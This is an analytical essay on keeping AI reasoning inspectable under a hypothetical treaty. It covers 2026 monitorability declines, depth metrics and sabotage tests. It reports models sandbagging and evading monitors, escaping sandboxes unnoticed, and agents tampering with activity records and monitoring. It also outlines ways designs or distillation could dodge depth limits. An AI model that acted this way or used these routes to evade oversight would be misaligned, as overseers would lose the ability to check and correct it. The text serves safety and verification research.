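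An AI could use the same ability to make legible models more efficient. The paper on weight-sparse models lists several known sources of waste in their training method, such as units that stop responding to anything, and A1 could fix these faster than people can. State A could also tell A1 to find the most capable design whose opaque serial depth stays below a set limit.

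## Did AI reasoning stay readable across the models of 2025 and 2026?

In late 2026, overseers could learn measurably less from the newest AI models' written reasoning than they could from models a year earlier, though they still catch a good deal by reading it. The decline affected more than one company, including OpenAI, which had tried to prevent it. This experience is the nearest thing States A and B have to a trial run, because the leading companies used their own AI heavily in building each new model and no treaty bound them.

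### The baseline in December 2025

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) presents the results of *Monitoring Monitorability*. The researchers built 13 evaluations spanning 24 test environments. In each, a second AI model, the monitor, reads what the tested model wrote and answers a question about that model's behaviour.

Some of the tests change one thing in the model's situation, for example by adding a hint to a question, and the monitor has to work out from the reasoning why the answer changed. Others use problems that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems, and the monitor has to identify which method the model used. In the rest, the monitor has to predict something the researchers can check for themselves, such as whether a model cheated on a coding task.

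The score multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears. If it catches 80 per cent of the cheating and clears 90 per cent of the honest work, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flagged everything would catch all the cheating but score zero, because it would clear none of the honest work.

Most frontier models were fairly monitorable. In almost every setting, reading the chain of thought worked much better than watching only actions and answers. Monitoring did worst on a test of whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is telling users what they want to hear. Asking follow-up questions, such as whether a hint had influenced the model, helped. The useful information came mostly from the new reasoning these questions prompted, because the models' direct answers were not very informative.

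The study also found that reinforcement learning did not noticeably reduce monitorability in two of OpenAI's frontier training runs, though the researchers did not rule out harm at a much larger scale. Model size mattered more. The researchers trained a family of models across a hundredfold range of pretraining compute and found that, at equal capability, a small model that reasoned at length was generally easier to monitor than a large model that reasoned briefly. Using the small model takes more computing each time it runs and gives up a little capability. OpenAI calls this trade-off a monitorability tax and thought developers might one day have to accept it. The researchers trained each model only once, so chance may account for part of the pattern.

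As late as March 2026, OpenAI was still finding that models struggled to control their chains of thought when told to.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Two days earlier, the news site The Information had reported, citing an anonymous source, that the model used recurrent depth, which lets a network do more computation before it writes anything. According to *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt responded that, if the report was true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

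Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", the company's model from 2023. He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. GPT-4 could do little in a single step, so Hashim infers that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning.

The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because Astra replaced GPT-5.6 Sol, not GPT-4, and Pachocki's figure doesn't show how deep Sol was. The case also raises doubts about the depth limit that States A and B considered, which was twice A1's depth. Astra stayed within a similar multiple of GPT-4's depth and was still much harder to monitor than Sol.

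OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists that loss among the most important things to know about the launch. Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better at controlling what the text contained. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the accompanying system card, which reports monitorability "significantly lower" than Sol's "across most output token lengths". Outputs of the same length therefore revealed less to a monitor, so the loss can't come only from Astra writing less.

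The news site Forkast reports that Astra's control over its chain of thought rose from 16.1 to 60.9 per cent, and calls this an improvement. OpenAI's overview confirms the rise but doesn't give the figures. The change is bad for an inspector, because the model has more control over what its reasoning shows. A model that can leave a subject out of its reasoning when told to might also be able to do so unprompted, but a test that gives the instruction can't show how often it does.

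OpenAI also instructed Astra to evade its monitors. The model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid messages inside ordinary-looking text, and concluded that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

Most other measures of alignment improved. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged about half as often as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI had also built tests with decoy targets after its agents compromised another company's systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, went for the decoys in 56 per cent of these tests, and Astra never did.

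These results could mean that Astra behaves better, or that it is better at recognising a test. Reading its reasoning would be the natural way to find out which, but that reasoning had just become weaker evidence. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. If State A made the same report about A2, State B would hear that the new system was better behaved and harder to check, and could do little to test whether it was better behaved.

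### Architecture and pretraining as causes

In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published three days after the launch, Pachocki (2026) gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely less and less on monitoring the chain of thought. First, models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI tries not to train the reasoning itself, but developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning separate from what is trained. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, better pretraining has made them much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all.

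Recurrent depth is not on the list. OpenAI's position is that the technique explains little or none of Astra's loss of monitorability.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the company, gives architecture a larger role. It measured monitorability indirectly, by how well a model performs without writing out its reasoning and how well it can control the reasoning it does write. Some architectural changes improved unwritten reasoning, and so did lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Developers work hard to lower perplexity because doing so generally makes a model more capable. The researchers call both measures imperfect but expect models to become harder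 to monitor as they scale.

It is harder to say how much each cause contributed to Astra. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) finds a strong correlation between a model's perplexity and what it can later do without written reasoning. According to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written digest of that post, Astra's ability without written reasoning was about 6.6 standard deviations above the trend for earlier models on one benchmark. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, was about 8 standard deviations above the trend on another. OpenAI's own trend line includes Astra as a data point, which makes Astra look ordinary.

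On that evidence, better pretraining explains a steady rise, and something else about the Astra models explains a jump. Looping is the obvious candidate, but a gap measured in standard deviations looks larger when the earlier models happen to lie close to the line, and Astra surely differed from them in other ways. Isolating the effect of looping would require comparing two versions of Astra trained identically except for the looping.

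A treaty that banned looped designs would therefore remove one cause and leave the other, which every developer pursues for ordinary reasons. Barlark summarizes the post as concluding that halting the growth of unwritten reasoning probably requires halting improvements in perplexity, and that even this would not be enough. The limits on pretraining loss that companies have discussed would at least restrain the growth that comes from pretraining, since perplexity is that loss on a different scale.

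A model's control over its reasoning text has separate causes. Wang, Low and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can increase this control, which makes OpenAI's reassuring result from December 2025 look less secure, though the two studies measured different things. Training on data generated by other models can also increase it. That finding should particularly worry State B, because A1 produces much of A2's training data. A2 may therefore learn to manage what its reasoning reveals through the handover itself, without anyone at State A intending it.

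### How much models can do without writing

Researchers use a time horizon to measure what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. They time people on many tasks, test the model on the same tasks with no written reasoning, and find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A horizon of 20 minutes means the model can do about half of the tasks that take a person 20 minutes, not that it thinks for that long.

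In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, researchers tested Astra on 37 benchmarks and found that many were too easy for it. It scored at least 98 per cent on ten. When a model passes nearly every task, the results can't show where it would start to fail. The main estimate of Astra's time horizon, based on the 31 benchmarks with short answers, was two and a half hours. The researchers did not believe this, so they added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. When a commenter asked what justified the assumption, the researchers answered that Astra already does badly on some much shorter puzzles, and conceded that the method is "not super principled".

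| Model and method | Time a person needs | Range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, same suite | 3 minutes | 50 seconds to 62 minutes |
| Astra, no adjustment | 2.5 hours | 13 minutes to no useful upper limit |
| Astra, outgrown benchmarks removed | 9 minutes | not given |
| Astra, ten imaginary benchmarks added | 19 minutes | 8 minutes to 1 hour |

The researchers' best guess for Astra is 15 to 40 minutes. They had predicted from data up to April 2026 that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028.

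The ranges for GPT-5.5 and Astra overlap, so the horizons alone are weak evidence of a jump. Scores on identical tasks are stronger evidence. Without written reasoning, accuracy rose from 39 to 77 per cent on competition mathematics and from 1 to 55 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks. Astra had a different system prompt, which may have helped it a little. It was barely better than GPT-5.5 at encoding hidden messages in text, at 75 per cent against 74, which fits OpenAI's failure to find any such messages in Astra's reasoning.

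Astra is much less reliable than the headline figure implies. The task length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time is only about a minute and a half. A system that needed its unwritten plans to work nearly every time would have to keep them short.

Commenters disagreed about how much an overseer should worry. One argued that four minutes of human-equivalent planning is enough for a model to decide to look for an escape route and pick harmless-looking first steps, and that it could do this any number of times during a long job. Another replied that even 15 to 60 minutes is too little for ambitious long-term plans if the company monitors the model competently. But this commenter doubted that the company would, and found the trend extremely concerning. Both comments assume that a model's ability to solve puzzles indicates its ability to plan covertly, which nobody has established.

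A smaller experiment in the same post complicates the use of depth limits. When the researchers appended a meaningless count from 1 to 500 to each competition mathematics problem, Astra's accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points. The extra text lets the network do more computation in parallel without lengthening its longest chain of steps. A checker that measures only depth would therefore miss this gain, and an inspector would learn nothing from reading the count.

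### Results from other companies

UK AISI tests models from several developers before release, so its December report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), is the best check on whether Astra was a special case.

凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model UK AISI had previously tested got beyond about 6 minutes. The 40-minute estimate covers only mathematics, but it matches the top of the 15-to-40-minute guess from the broader set of tasks.

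Recent models were also better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. This is somewhat reassuring for inspectors, because a model whose plan needs very long reasoning has more chances to include something it is trying to leave out.

In another experiment, UK AISI told models to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a system can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest simulated sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The newest model tested, which UK AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, did so in 32 per cent.

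The 45 per cent figure comes from UK AISI's test of a pre-release version with its safeguards off. It excludes the episodes in which the model refused to try, which made up 64 per cent of the model's total. If the model refused that often in the weakest sandbox too, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 of every 100 episodes there. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. For a treaty, the result mainly matters for an inspector whom State A allows to see what A2 does but not what it writes.

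In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of episodes. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. If State B announces an inspection in advance, its inspectors might therefore have less reasoning to read, even if nobody at State A has prepared for the visit.

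Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessor, so the loss was not limited to OpenAI or to one architecture. But reading the reasoning still works in some serious cases. OpenAI reported that its agents tried to alter their own activity records and weaken the monitoring of internal work, but that their reasoning stayed transparent as they did so. METR found no evidence that the agents had successfully tampered with the reasoning.

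### Good intentions without an agreement

OpenAI had taken steps to keep its models' reasoning readable. According to Pachocki, when the company released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the chain of thought from users mainly to protect the reasoning from pressure to look acceptable, and it has since tried not to supervise the reasoning in training. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki also co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues that asked developers to measure and report monitorability.

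OpenAI reported the result prominently even though it was unflattering, so the voluntary norm seems to have worked for disclosure. But the norm did not stop OpenAI from releasing a model that was harder to monitor, and no agreement required it to hold the model back.

The company had reasons to go ahead. Hashim notes that recurrent depth makes a smaller, cheaper model perform better. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki writes that OpenAI steers its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that they are needed to defend against other people's AI. Rival governments would find that argument at least as persuasive as a company does, and it gets stronger whenever a rival moves ahead.

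He thinks no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards.

The evidence doesn't show that a binding agreement would have prevented OpenAI's loss of monitorability. There is no group of companies with such an agreement to compare it with, and part of the loss came with better pretraining, which a treaty about architecture would not have affected. OpenAI's wish to preserve monitorability also had a limit. In 2025 its researchers had described how to recover some by running smaller models for longer, but the company still released Astra, which was less monitorable than Sol.

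Some of the loss may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* tested extra training on three models whose reasoning had become less informative: one through compression, one through learning to evade a monitor and one through training on synthetic documents. All three improved, and the training did not use a monitor that the models could have learned to fool. It is unclear whether the method would work on a model like Astra, and a developer would still have to choose to use it. UK AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

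A treaty that required only a sincere effort to keep reasoning readable would not have been enough, because OpenAI could have signed it, complied throughout 2026, and still given State B's inspectors a less readable model in September.

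## Can inspectability be measured before a successor is trained?

Monitorability tests need a finished model, so by the time State B learned that A2 was hard to read, State A would have paid for the training run and would want to use the result. Researchers can now calculate from a design alone how much reasoning a model could do without writing anything down. This figure covers only part of legibility, because researchers can't calculate whether people will understand what the model does write. It also doesn't measure an inspector's access.

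### From layers to circuits

Counting each layer as one step, as in the earlier example of A1 and A2, is too crude for real networks. It's unclear whether a normalisation step counts as a layer, and a builder could halve the count by relabelling each pair of layers as one. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) avoids the problem by breaking the whole computation into elementary operations.

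A network can be treated as a circuit made of gates. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates that don't depend on each other can run at the same time, so depth counts only the steps that must happen in sequence. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because four pairs can be added at once, then two pairs, then one. In general, adding n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up.

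Many circuits can compute the same function f, and a network's depth is that of the shallowest:

Depth(f) = minimum over circuits C of (maximum over paths P in C of the length of P)

The minimum covers only circuits of reasonable size. Otherwise, a gigantic lookup table listing the right output for every input would count, and it could be shallow no matter how long the network's own reasoning was.

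To get from depth to opaque serial depth, someone has to mark the points in the computation that people can read. In an ordinary language model, these are the prompt and every token the model writes. For each readable point u, let f_u be the function that computes it from earlier readable points. Then

opaque serial depth = maximum over readable points u of Depth(f_u)

Finding the shallowest circuit is probably intractable, so researchers instead compute an upper bound on its depth from the network as its engineers wrote it. The algorithm starts at a readable point and works backwards through the operations that feed it, adding up their depths. Where the path branches, it follows the deepest branch. It stops when it reaches another readable point. The bound is the largest total from any starting point.

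### A small network and a real one

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit's last step is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and applies ReLU (1 step), for a depth of 2.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights simultaneously (1), adds the four products in pairs (2) and applies ReLU (1), for a depth of 4.
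- The output unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds the products (2), for a depth of 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. If people could read the second hidden layer's output, the longest unreadable stretch would drop to 2 + 4 = 6 without any change to the network.

The same method works on Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The smallest has 26 layers. Of these, 22 use only the last 512 tokens, and each has a depth of 169. The other four use the whole text, so each has a depth of 181 at the model's maximum length of 32,768 tokens. Reading in a token and choosing the next one add 48 steps, so the bound is 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490.

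| Gemma 3 model | Layers | Bound worked out by hand | Bound from the automatic calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The calculator's bounds are about 28 per cent higher than those worked out by hand because it misses some shortcuts, but it takes seconds rather than the hours that working by hand can take. It needs the model's code but not trained weights, so State B's inspectors could run it on A2 before A2 was trained.

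### How depth grows in different designs

The measure is most useful for separating designs whose depth barely grows with the length of the text from designs whose depth grows in proportion to it. In this table, L is the number of layers, D the width of the network, T the number of tokens in the text and K the number of latent reasoning steps. The formulas omit constant factors.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows roughly as |
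|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D |
| Latent chain of thought | K × L × (log T + log D) |
| Unreadable memory that persists between tasks | no limit |

Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 steps to the depth of the smallest Gemma 3. A recurrent network passes a hidden state from each token to the next, so doubling the length of a long text nearly doubles the network's depth. If the smallest Gemma 3 reasoned for 1,000 steps in hidden states, its depth would be about 4.5 million.

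Unreadable memory is the worst case because a system could read a stored list of activations, work on it, store the result and return to it the next day, adding to the chain of unreadable computation each time. Memory stored as readable text does not increase the depth. Inspectors would therefore have good reason to ask about A2's memory format before asking about its layers.

Some recurrent designs are shallower than they look, because depth refers to the shallowest equivalent circuit. Mamba usually carries a hidden state from token to token, but it has a mathematically equivalent form that computes each token directly from the text so far. A Mamba model is therefore only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer.

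### Deciding what is readable before training

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave the user to decide which points are readable, and suggest two ways to do so. One is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at a given point. The other is to consider what training optimised that information for. Text that a model learned by imitating human writing is probably readable, but heavy reinforcement learning could change that. They also suggest rewording the reasoning to see whether performance falls, which would indicate that the model had relied on something other than the ordinary meaning.

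Tests like these need a trained model. If reinforcement learning made A2's reasoning unreadable, its opaque serial depth would jump from a few thousand to millions, but by then State A would already have paid for the training.

In September 2026, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, first published a version that inspectors can apply beforehand. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count a model's output as readable only if it is rooted in natural language. That requires three things:

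- Pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material at that point. Code, images and audio qualify as well as prose.
- The model can output only tokens whose meaning came from that pretraining, apart from a few markers with a defined purpose. This excludes hidden states and invented vocabularies.
- Developers have not modified the model to treat its tokens as some other type of data, such as encoded activations.

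They add that training must not send corrections back through the text as if it were another layer of the network. That could tune the tokens to whatever helps the next step, regardless of what they mean to people.

NLS depth is the depth between "natural-language-rooted" points. An inspector can work it out from the architecture, the training recipe and the planned settings.

Sheffield and colleagues also allow more powerful gates, which can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. Several operations then fit into one gate, and the bound for the smallest Gemma 3 drops from 4,490 to 1,954 without any change to the model. A depth figure therefore means little unless the reader knows how it was calculated. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that a company with a secret design report its depth as a multiple of an open model's, calculated in the same way. Pachocki gave an assurance that Astra's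 depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but GPT-4's design is also secret.

For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and a maximum text length of S tokens, NLS depth is roughly

L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

with each logarithm rounded up. Suppose A1 has 100 layers, a width of 4,096 and a maximum length of about a million tokens. Each layer contributes 4 × 12 + 20 + 17 = 85 steps, so A1's depth is about 8,500. An A2 that ran the same layers eight times per token would have a depth of about 68,000.

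No open-weight model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000, and Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that. Depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses per token, so a model that uses sixteen times as many is only about twice as deep. If spending on training compute keeps growing at its historical rate, depth would double every three to four years. Running the layers eight times would increase depth in one generation by as much as about a decade of that growth.

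DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3 stand out for their depth. Each of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 61 layers runs two small normalisation routines of 100 steps each, which add 12,200 steps in total. Each routine works on just 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it could not carry out any dangerous reasoning, and Sheffield and colleagues consider the high figure a flaw in their definition. Kimi-K3 is deeper because it uses a type of attention that maintains a running state, which they find somewhat concerning. Both models would exceed a limit set just above the ordinary range, so somebody would have to judge which one to exempt.

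### DiffusionGemma and the importance of classification

DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in June 2026, has two very different depths depending on how one classifies its intermediate steps. It fills a block of 256 positions with random tokens and then revises the whole block up to 48 times, rather than writing one token at a time. Each revision passes on the current tokens, which people can read. It also passes on, for each position, a list of numbers that blends the likely tokens and that people can't read directly.

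Engels, McDougall and colleagues ran the automatic calculator on DiffusionGemma and on Gemma 4 26B, the standard model it was adapted from (*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, 2026).

| Model | Upper bound | Multiple of Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate steps readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate steps unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

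The highest figure assumes the model makes all 48 revisions, but it usually stops after 12 to 16, which would reduce the depth to about a third.

To find out which classification was right, Engels and colleagues rebuilt each blend so that it distinguished only the tokens the model gave a probability above 3 per cent. Performance on coding, mathematics and science tests barely changed, so whatever else the blends contained seemed unnecessary. Even in the earliest revisions, more than 85 per cent of the tokens still distinguished were guesses at the final word in that position or a nearby one, or were close in meaning to it. DiffusionGemma was also about as monitorable as Gemma 4 on the tests that allowed a comparison. But those tests involved answers many blocks long, and between blocks DiffusionGemma works much like an ordinary model.

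An inspector who reads only the finished text can still miss a step. In one experiment, DiffusionGemma had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. In some successful attempts, the model first wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers and then replaced it with "Gold". The answer therefore lacked a digit that the calculation had depended on, but an inspector with a log of the revisions would have seen it.

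Sheffield and colleagues classify DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model because the blends are not natural language. Under their rules, even the rebuilt blends would count as unreadable, since the model's ordinary pretraining never included mixtures of several tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think such mixtures should count as readable if they come from a model trained in the ordinary way. The choice between these two rules changes the figure by a factor of 26.

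The stricter rule suits a legibility agreement better. The case for the low figure rests on experiments with a finished model, and Engels and colleagues warn that a different training method or a large amount of reinforcement learning might make a similar model much more opaque. They also work for the company that built DiffusionGemma. They published the weaknesses of their own case, but State A's engineers would have less reason to do that for A2. However, the stricter rule would sometimes exclude a design that people could read.

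### What a low figure leaves out

NLS depth stays the same if ordinary post-training turns a model's reasoning into gibberish, so A2 could have the same depth as A1 and write nothing a person could follow. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want a figure available before training. They considered requiring the reasoning to stay legible, but feared that developers would then train it to look like clean English, which could make it less honest.

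Every published figure is also only an upper bound. If A2's bound is 9,000, inspectors know that it can't perform a longer unreadable chain, but if the bound is 90,000, the true depth may be far lower. Engels and colleagues found that the calculator can overstate the depth of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. It counts a sorting step that engineers include only for efficiency, which helps explain why Gemma 4 26B gets a higher bound (21,235) than the larger Gemma 4 31B (13,750). A few months earlier, Brown-Cohen and colleagues had used the same calculator to argue that mixture-of-experts designs are probably shallower than others.

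State A could have A1 search for circuits that lower the depth bounds on its own designs. This would be legitimate if the new circuit did the same computation, which B's inspectors could check. But an inspector who compared a carefully optimised bound for A2 with a rough one for A1 might conclude that A2 was shallower when it was actually deeper.

The settings also have to match the ones State A uses. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes Ryan Greenblatt's concern that Astra might have a "dial" that is currently set to a low depth but could easily be turned up. A looped A2 could pass at two loops and then be run at sixteen.

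### What a shallow model can learn from a deep one

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, a paper from 2013, found that shallow networks could match some deep ones if they learned from a deep network's outputs, but did worse when they learned from the labelled data. So depth helped the teacher find a good solution that a shallower network could then use.

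State A could exploit this by building a very deep A2, keeping it in the laboratory and using it to train a shallow A3. Inspectors would correctly find that A3 had low depth. But suppose A2 had spent 100,000 unreadable steps devising a code for hiding messages in ordinary sentences. A3 might never have invented the code, but it could learn to use it, which takes far fewer steps. Sheffield and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest that companies disclose any use of high-depth models in distillation, which their measure does not count.

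But a student can't learn to do everything its teacher does. *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (2016) reports that distillation made shallow image-recognition networks more accurate, but they were still less accurate than deep ones. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) describes a similar gap in language models. Its students learned to reproduce the internal state that a looped teacher reaches after its last loop. When the teacher looped 5 times, students of two sizes scored 0.9 and 2.2 points lower than it. With 25 loops, the gaps grew to 2.4 and 3.9 points.

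These were small models on ordinary benchmarks, and nobody has measured how well concealment transfers from a deep model to a shallow one. The results suggest that A3 would inherit A2's conclusions and habits more easily than A2's ability to work out long new plans in secret. That is still a serious problem for B, because A3 may need only a prepared plan.

### Could an AI designer meet the number and defeat its purpose?

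If State A told A1 to find the most capable design below a certain depth, A1 would favour whatever kinds of unwritten reasoning the depth measure doesn't count, even if it didn't intend to deceive anyone.

Sheffield and colleagues have anticipated one such design, in which a network could turn its activations into a long block of text, read the text back in and recover the activations almost perfectly. The depth would look low because every step would pass through words, but the words would only encode hidden states. Their rule against treating tokens as another type of data excludes this design, but inspectors have to understand the training recipe to apply the rule, and A1 may have written the recipe too. Inspectors could easily reject a recipe that openly trained A2 to encode activations, but one that rewarded A2 only for correct answers would pass, even if A2 gradually developed its own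 code.

A designer could also add depth through the cache, where a transformer stores results from earlier tokens. In some looped designs, the early loops on one token can use results from the late loops on the previous token. The chain of computation then runs through the whole text, even if the model loops only a few times per token. The full definition counts this chain, so the depth of such a design grows in proportion to the length of the text. An inspector who asked only for the number of loops per token would miss this growth.

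Depth is also a poor measure of hidden communication between agents. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) warns in a footnote that agents could share parts of their caches and communicate unreadably while adding little to the depth. A thousand agents linked this way could do far more hidden work than one, mostly in parallel. Sheffield and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring the total computation that a group of models can perform without exchanging readable text.

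Succession itself does not add to a system's measured depth. When A1 writes A2's training code or generates its training data, Sheffield and colleagues treat that as part of the process that produces A2, not as part of A2's reasoning, provided that A1's contribution passes through something readable such as code. This is sensible for a measure of a single system, since otherwise every trained model would have an enormous depth. But the count restarts with each generation, so a long line of shallow systems could accumulate tendencies that no inspector had seen develop.

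Redwood Research proposes a second measurement that would expose some of these gaps. It compares how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning with how capable the model is overall. If A2 were no deeper than A1 but its ability without written reasoning had grown much faster than its general ability, inspectors would know that A1 had found something that depth does not measure. They could make this comparison only after State A had trained A2.

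## What could a treaty require each successor to inherit?

States A and B could write three kinds of obligation into an inheritance clause, the treaty term that requires every new generation to be at least as inspectable as a stated standard. They could limit how either side builds a system, for example by capping its opaque serial depth. They could require a finished system to pass a test before anyone uses it. Or they could require each side to report what it is building and how readable the result is. A clause needs all three, because a design limit doesn't cover what training does to a system, a test comes after State A has paid for the training run, and reporting doesn't stop either side from building or using a system.

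The standard should also stay fixed from one generation to the next. If the clause capped each successor's depth at twice its predecessor's, ten successors in a row could comply and the tenth could still be 2^10 = 1,024 times as deep as the original. If each successor could lose a tenth of its predecessor's score on a monitorability test, only about a third of the original score could remain after ten handovers. Comparing every generation with one reference model, named in the treaty, avoids this.

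### Limiting the design or testing the result

A ban on a type of design is the simplest obligation to write, and Microsoft has drafted one for its own models. *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the company's draft code of conduct prohibits its models from using neuralese, or latent reasoning, to think or to communicate with other AI systems.

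Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, would instead test for the harm such designs might do. In *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* (2026), he argues that latent reasoning matters almost entirely because it could help a model hide sabotage from auditors and monitors. AI companies' risk reports rely heavily on the claim that current models can't yet do this without revealing it in their chain of thought. If latent reasoning makes sabotage no easier to hide, as its defenders believe, tests should be able to show that.

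Under one proposal, AI companies would agree to use a model internally only if it can't sabotage their work without a monitor catching it. In each test, the model has an ordinary main task and a difficult, harmful side task, such as planting a security hole while fixing a bug. A monitor of similar capability looks for anything suspicious, using whatever interpretability methods the company uses in practice. The testers first get the model to perform as well as it can, because they want to know whether it could fool the monitor, regardless of what it would do by default.

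The rule doesn't mention any architecture. A company whose model fools the monitor can build a better monitor, or undo whatever made the model harder to read. Another contributor to the thread points out that this makes the rule a kind of cap on capability. Unwritten reasoning improves with scale, so monitoring would have to keep up with it, which an architecture ban would not require.

Hubinger's proposal covers internal use, which is where A2 would work on A3, but it would need one large change to serve a treaty. His test shows whether A2 can hide sabotage from its own developer, whereas State B has more to fear from plans that State A knows about and wants A2 to hide. Even if State A's monitor catches everything, State B learns only what State A passes on, so State B or a neutral body would have to run the monitor. State A probably wouldn't hand over its best interpretability tools for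 this, so A2 might fool that monitor even though it couldn't fool State A's.

Hubinger thinks the trickiest detail is how much pressure testers should put on the model to evade the monitor. For now, he would train the model to complete similar sabotage tasks without alerting the monitor, and he expects current models would still fail. In the long run, he thinks training directly against the monitor is too severe, and he would apply only about as much pressure as the model's ordinary training does. Rival states would find it hard to agree on that amount, because State B would need State A's training records to know how much pressure ordinary training applied.

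A treaty could instead specify a fixed level of effort. Redwood Research lists four levels: a plain instruction to avoid getting caught, an optimised prompt, fine-tuning on hidden sabotage, and heavy training. It considers some fine-tuning necessary in case the model is deliberately underperforming.

### The case for settling the architecture first

A contributor who broadly supports Hubinger's proposal replies that it is hard to win a dispute over a model once it exists. By then, many people have worked hard on it and have strong reasons to ship it, as OpenAI's release of Astra suggests. They would argue that the testers pushed too hard or that the tests don't resemble real use. Repeating a training run with a different architecture is extremely expensive, so the contributor expects half-measures, such as a little fine-tuning to "fix" monitorability, followed by another argument about whether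 the fix worked. The dispute would recur with every new model.

Even a fair test can be disputed. Suppose the treaty allows a system to escape its monitor in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts, and inspectors pass A2 only if the monitor catches all of its 59 independent escape attempts. A system that escapes 5 per cent of the time would pass with probability 0.95^59, or about 5 per cent, so the test is suitably strict. But an A2 that escapes only 2 per cent of the time, well within the limit, would fail about 70 per cent of such inspections. State A's engineers could correctly complain that inspectors often reject compliant systems. Running more attempts and tolerating a few escapes would make these wrongful rejections less common but not eliminate them.

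The same contributor also objects that sabotage tests cover only behaviour people already know to look for. Reading a chain of thought sometimes reveals problems that nobody was testing for. A2 could do as well as A1 on every test and still give inspectors much less chance of finding something unexpected.

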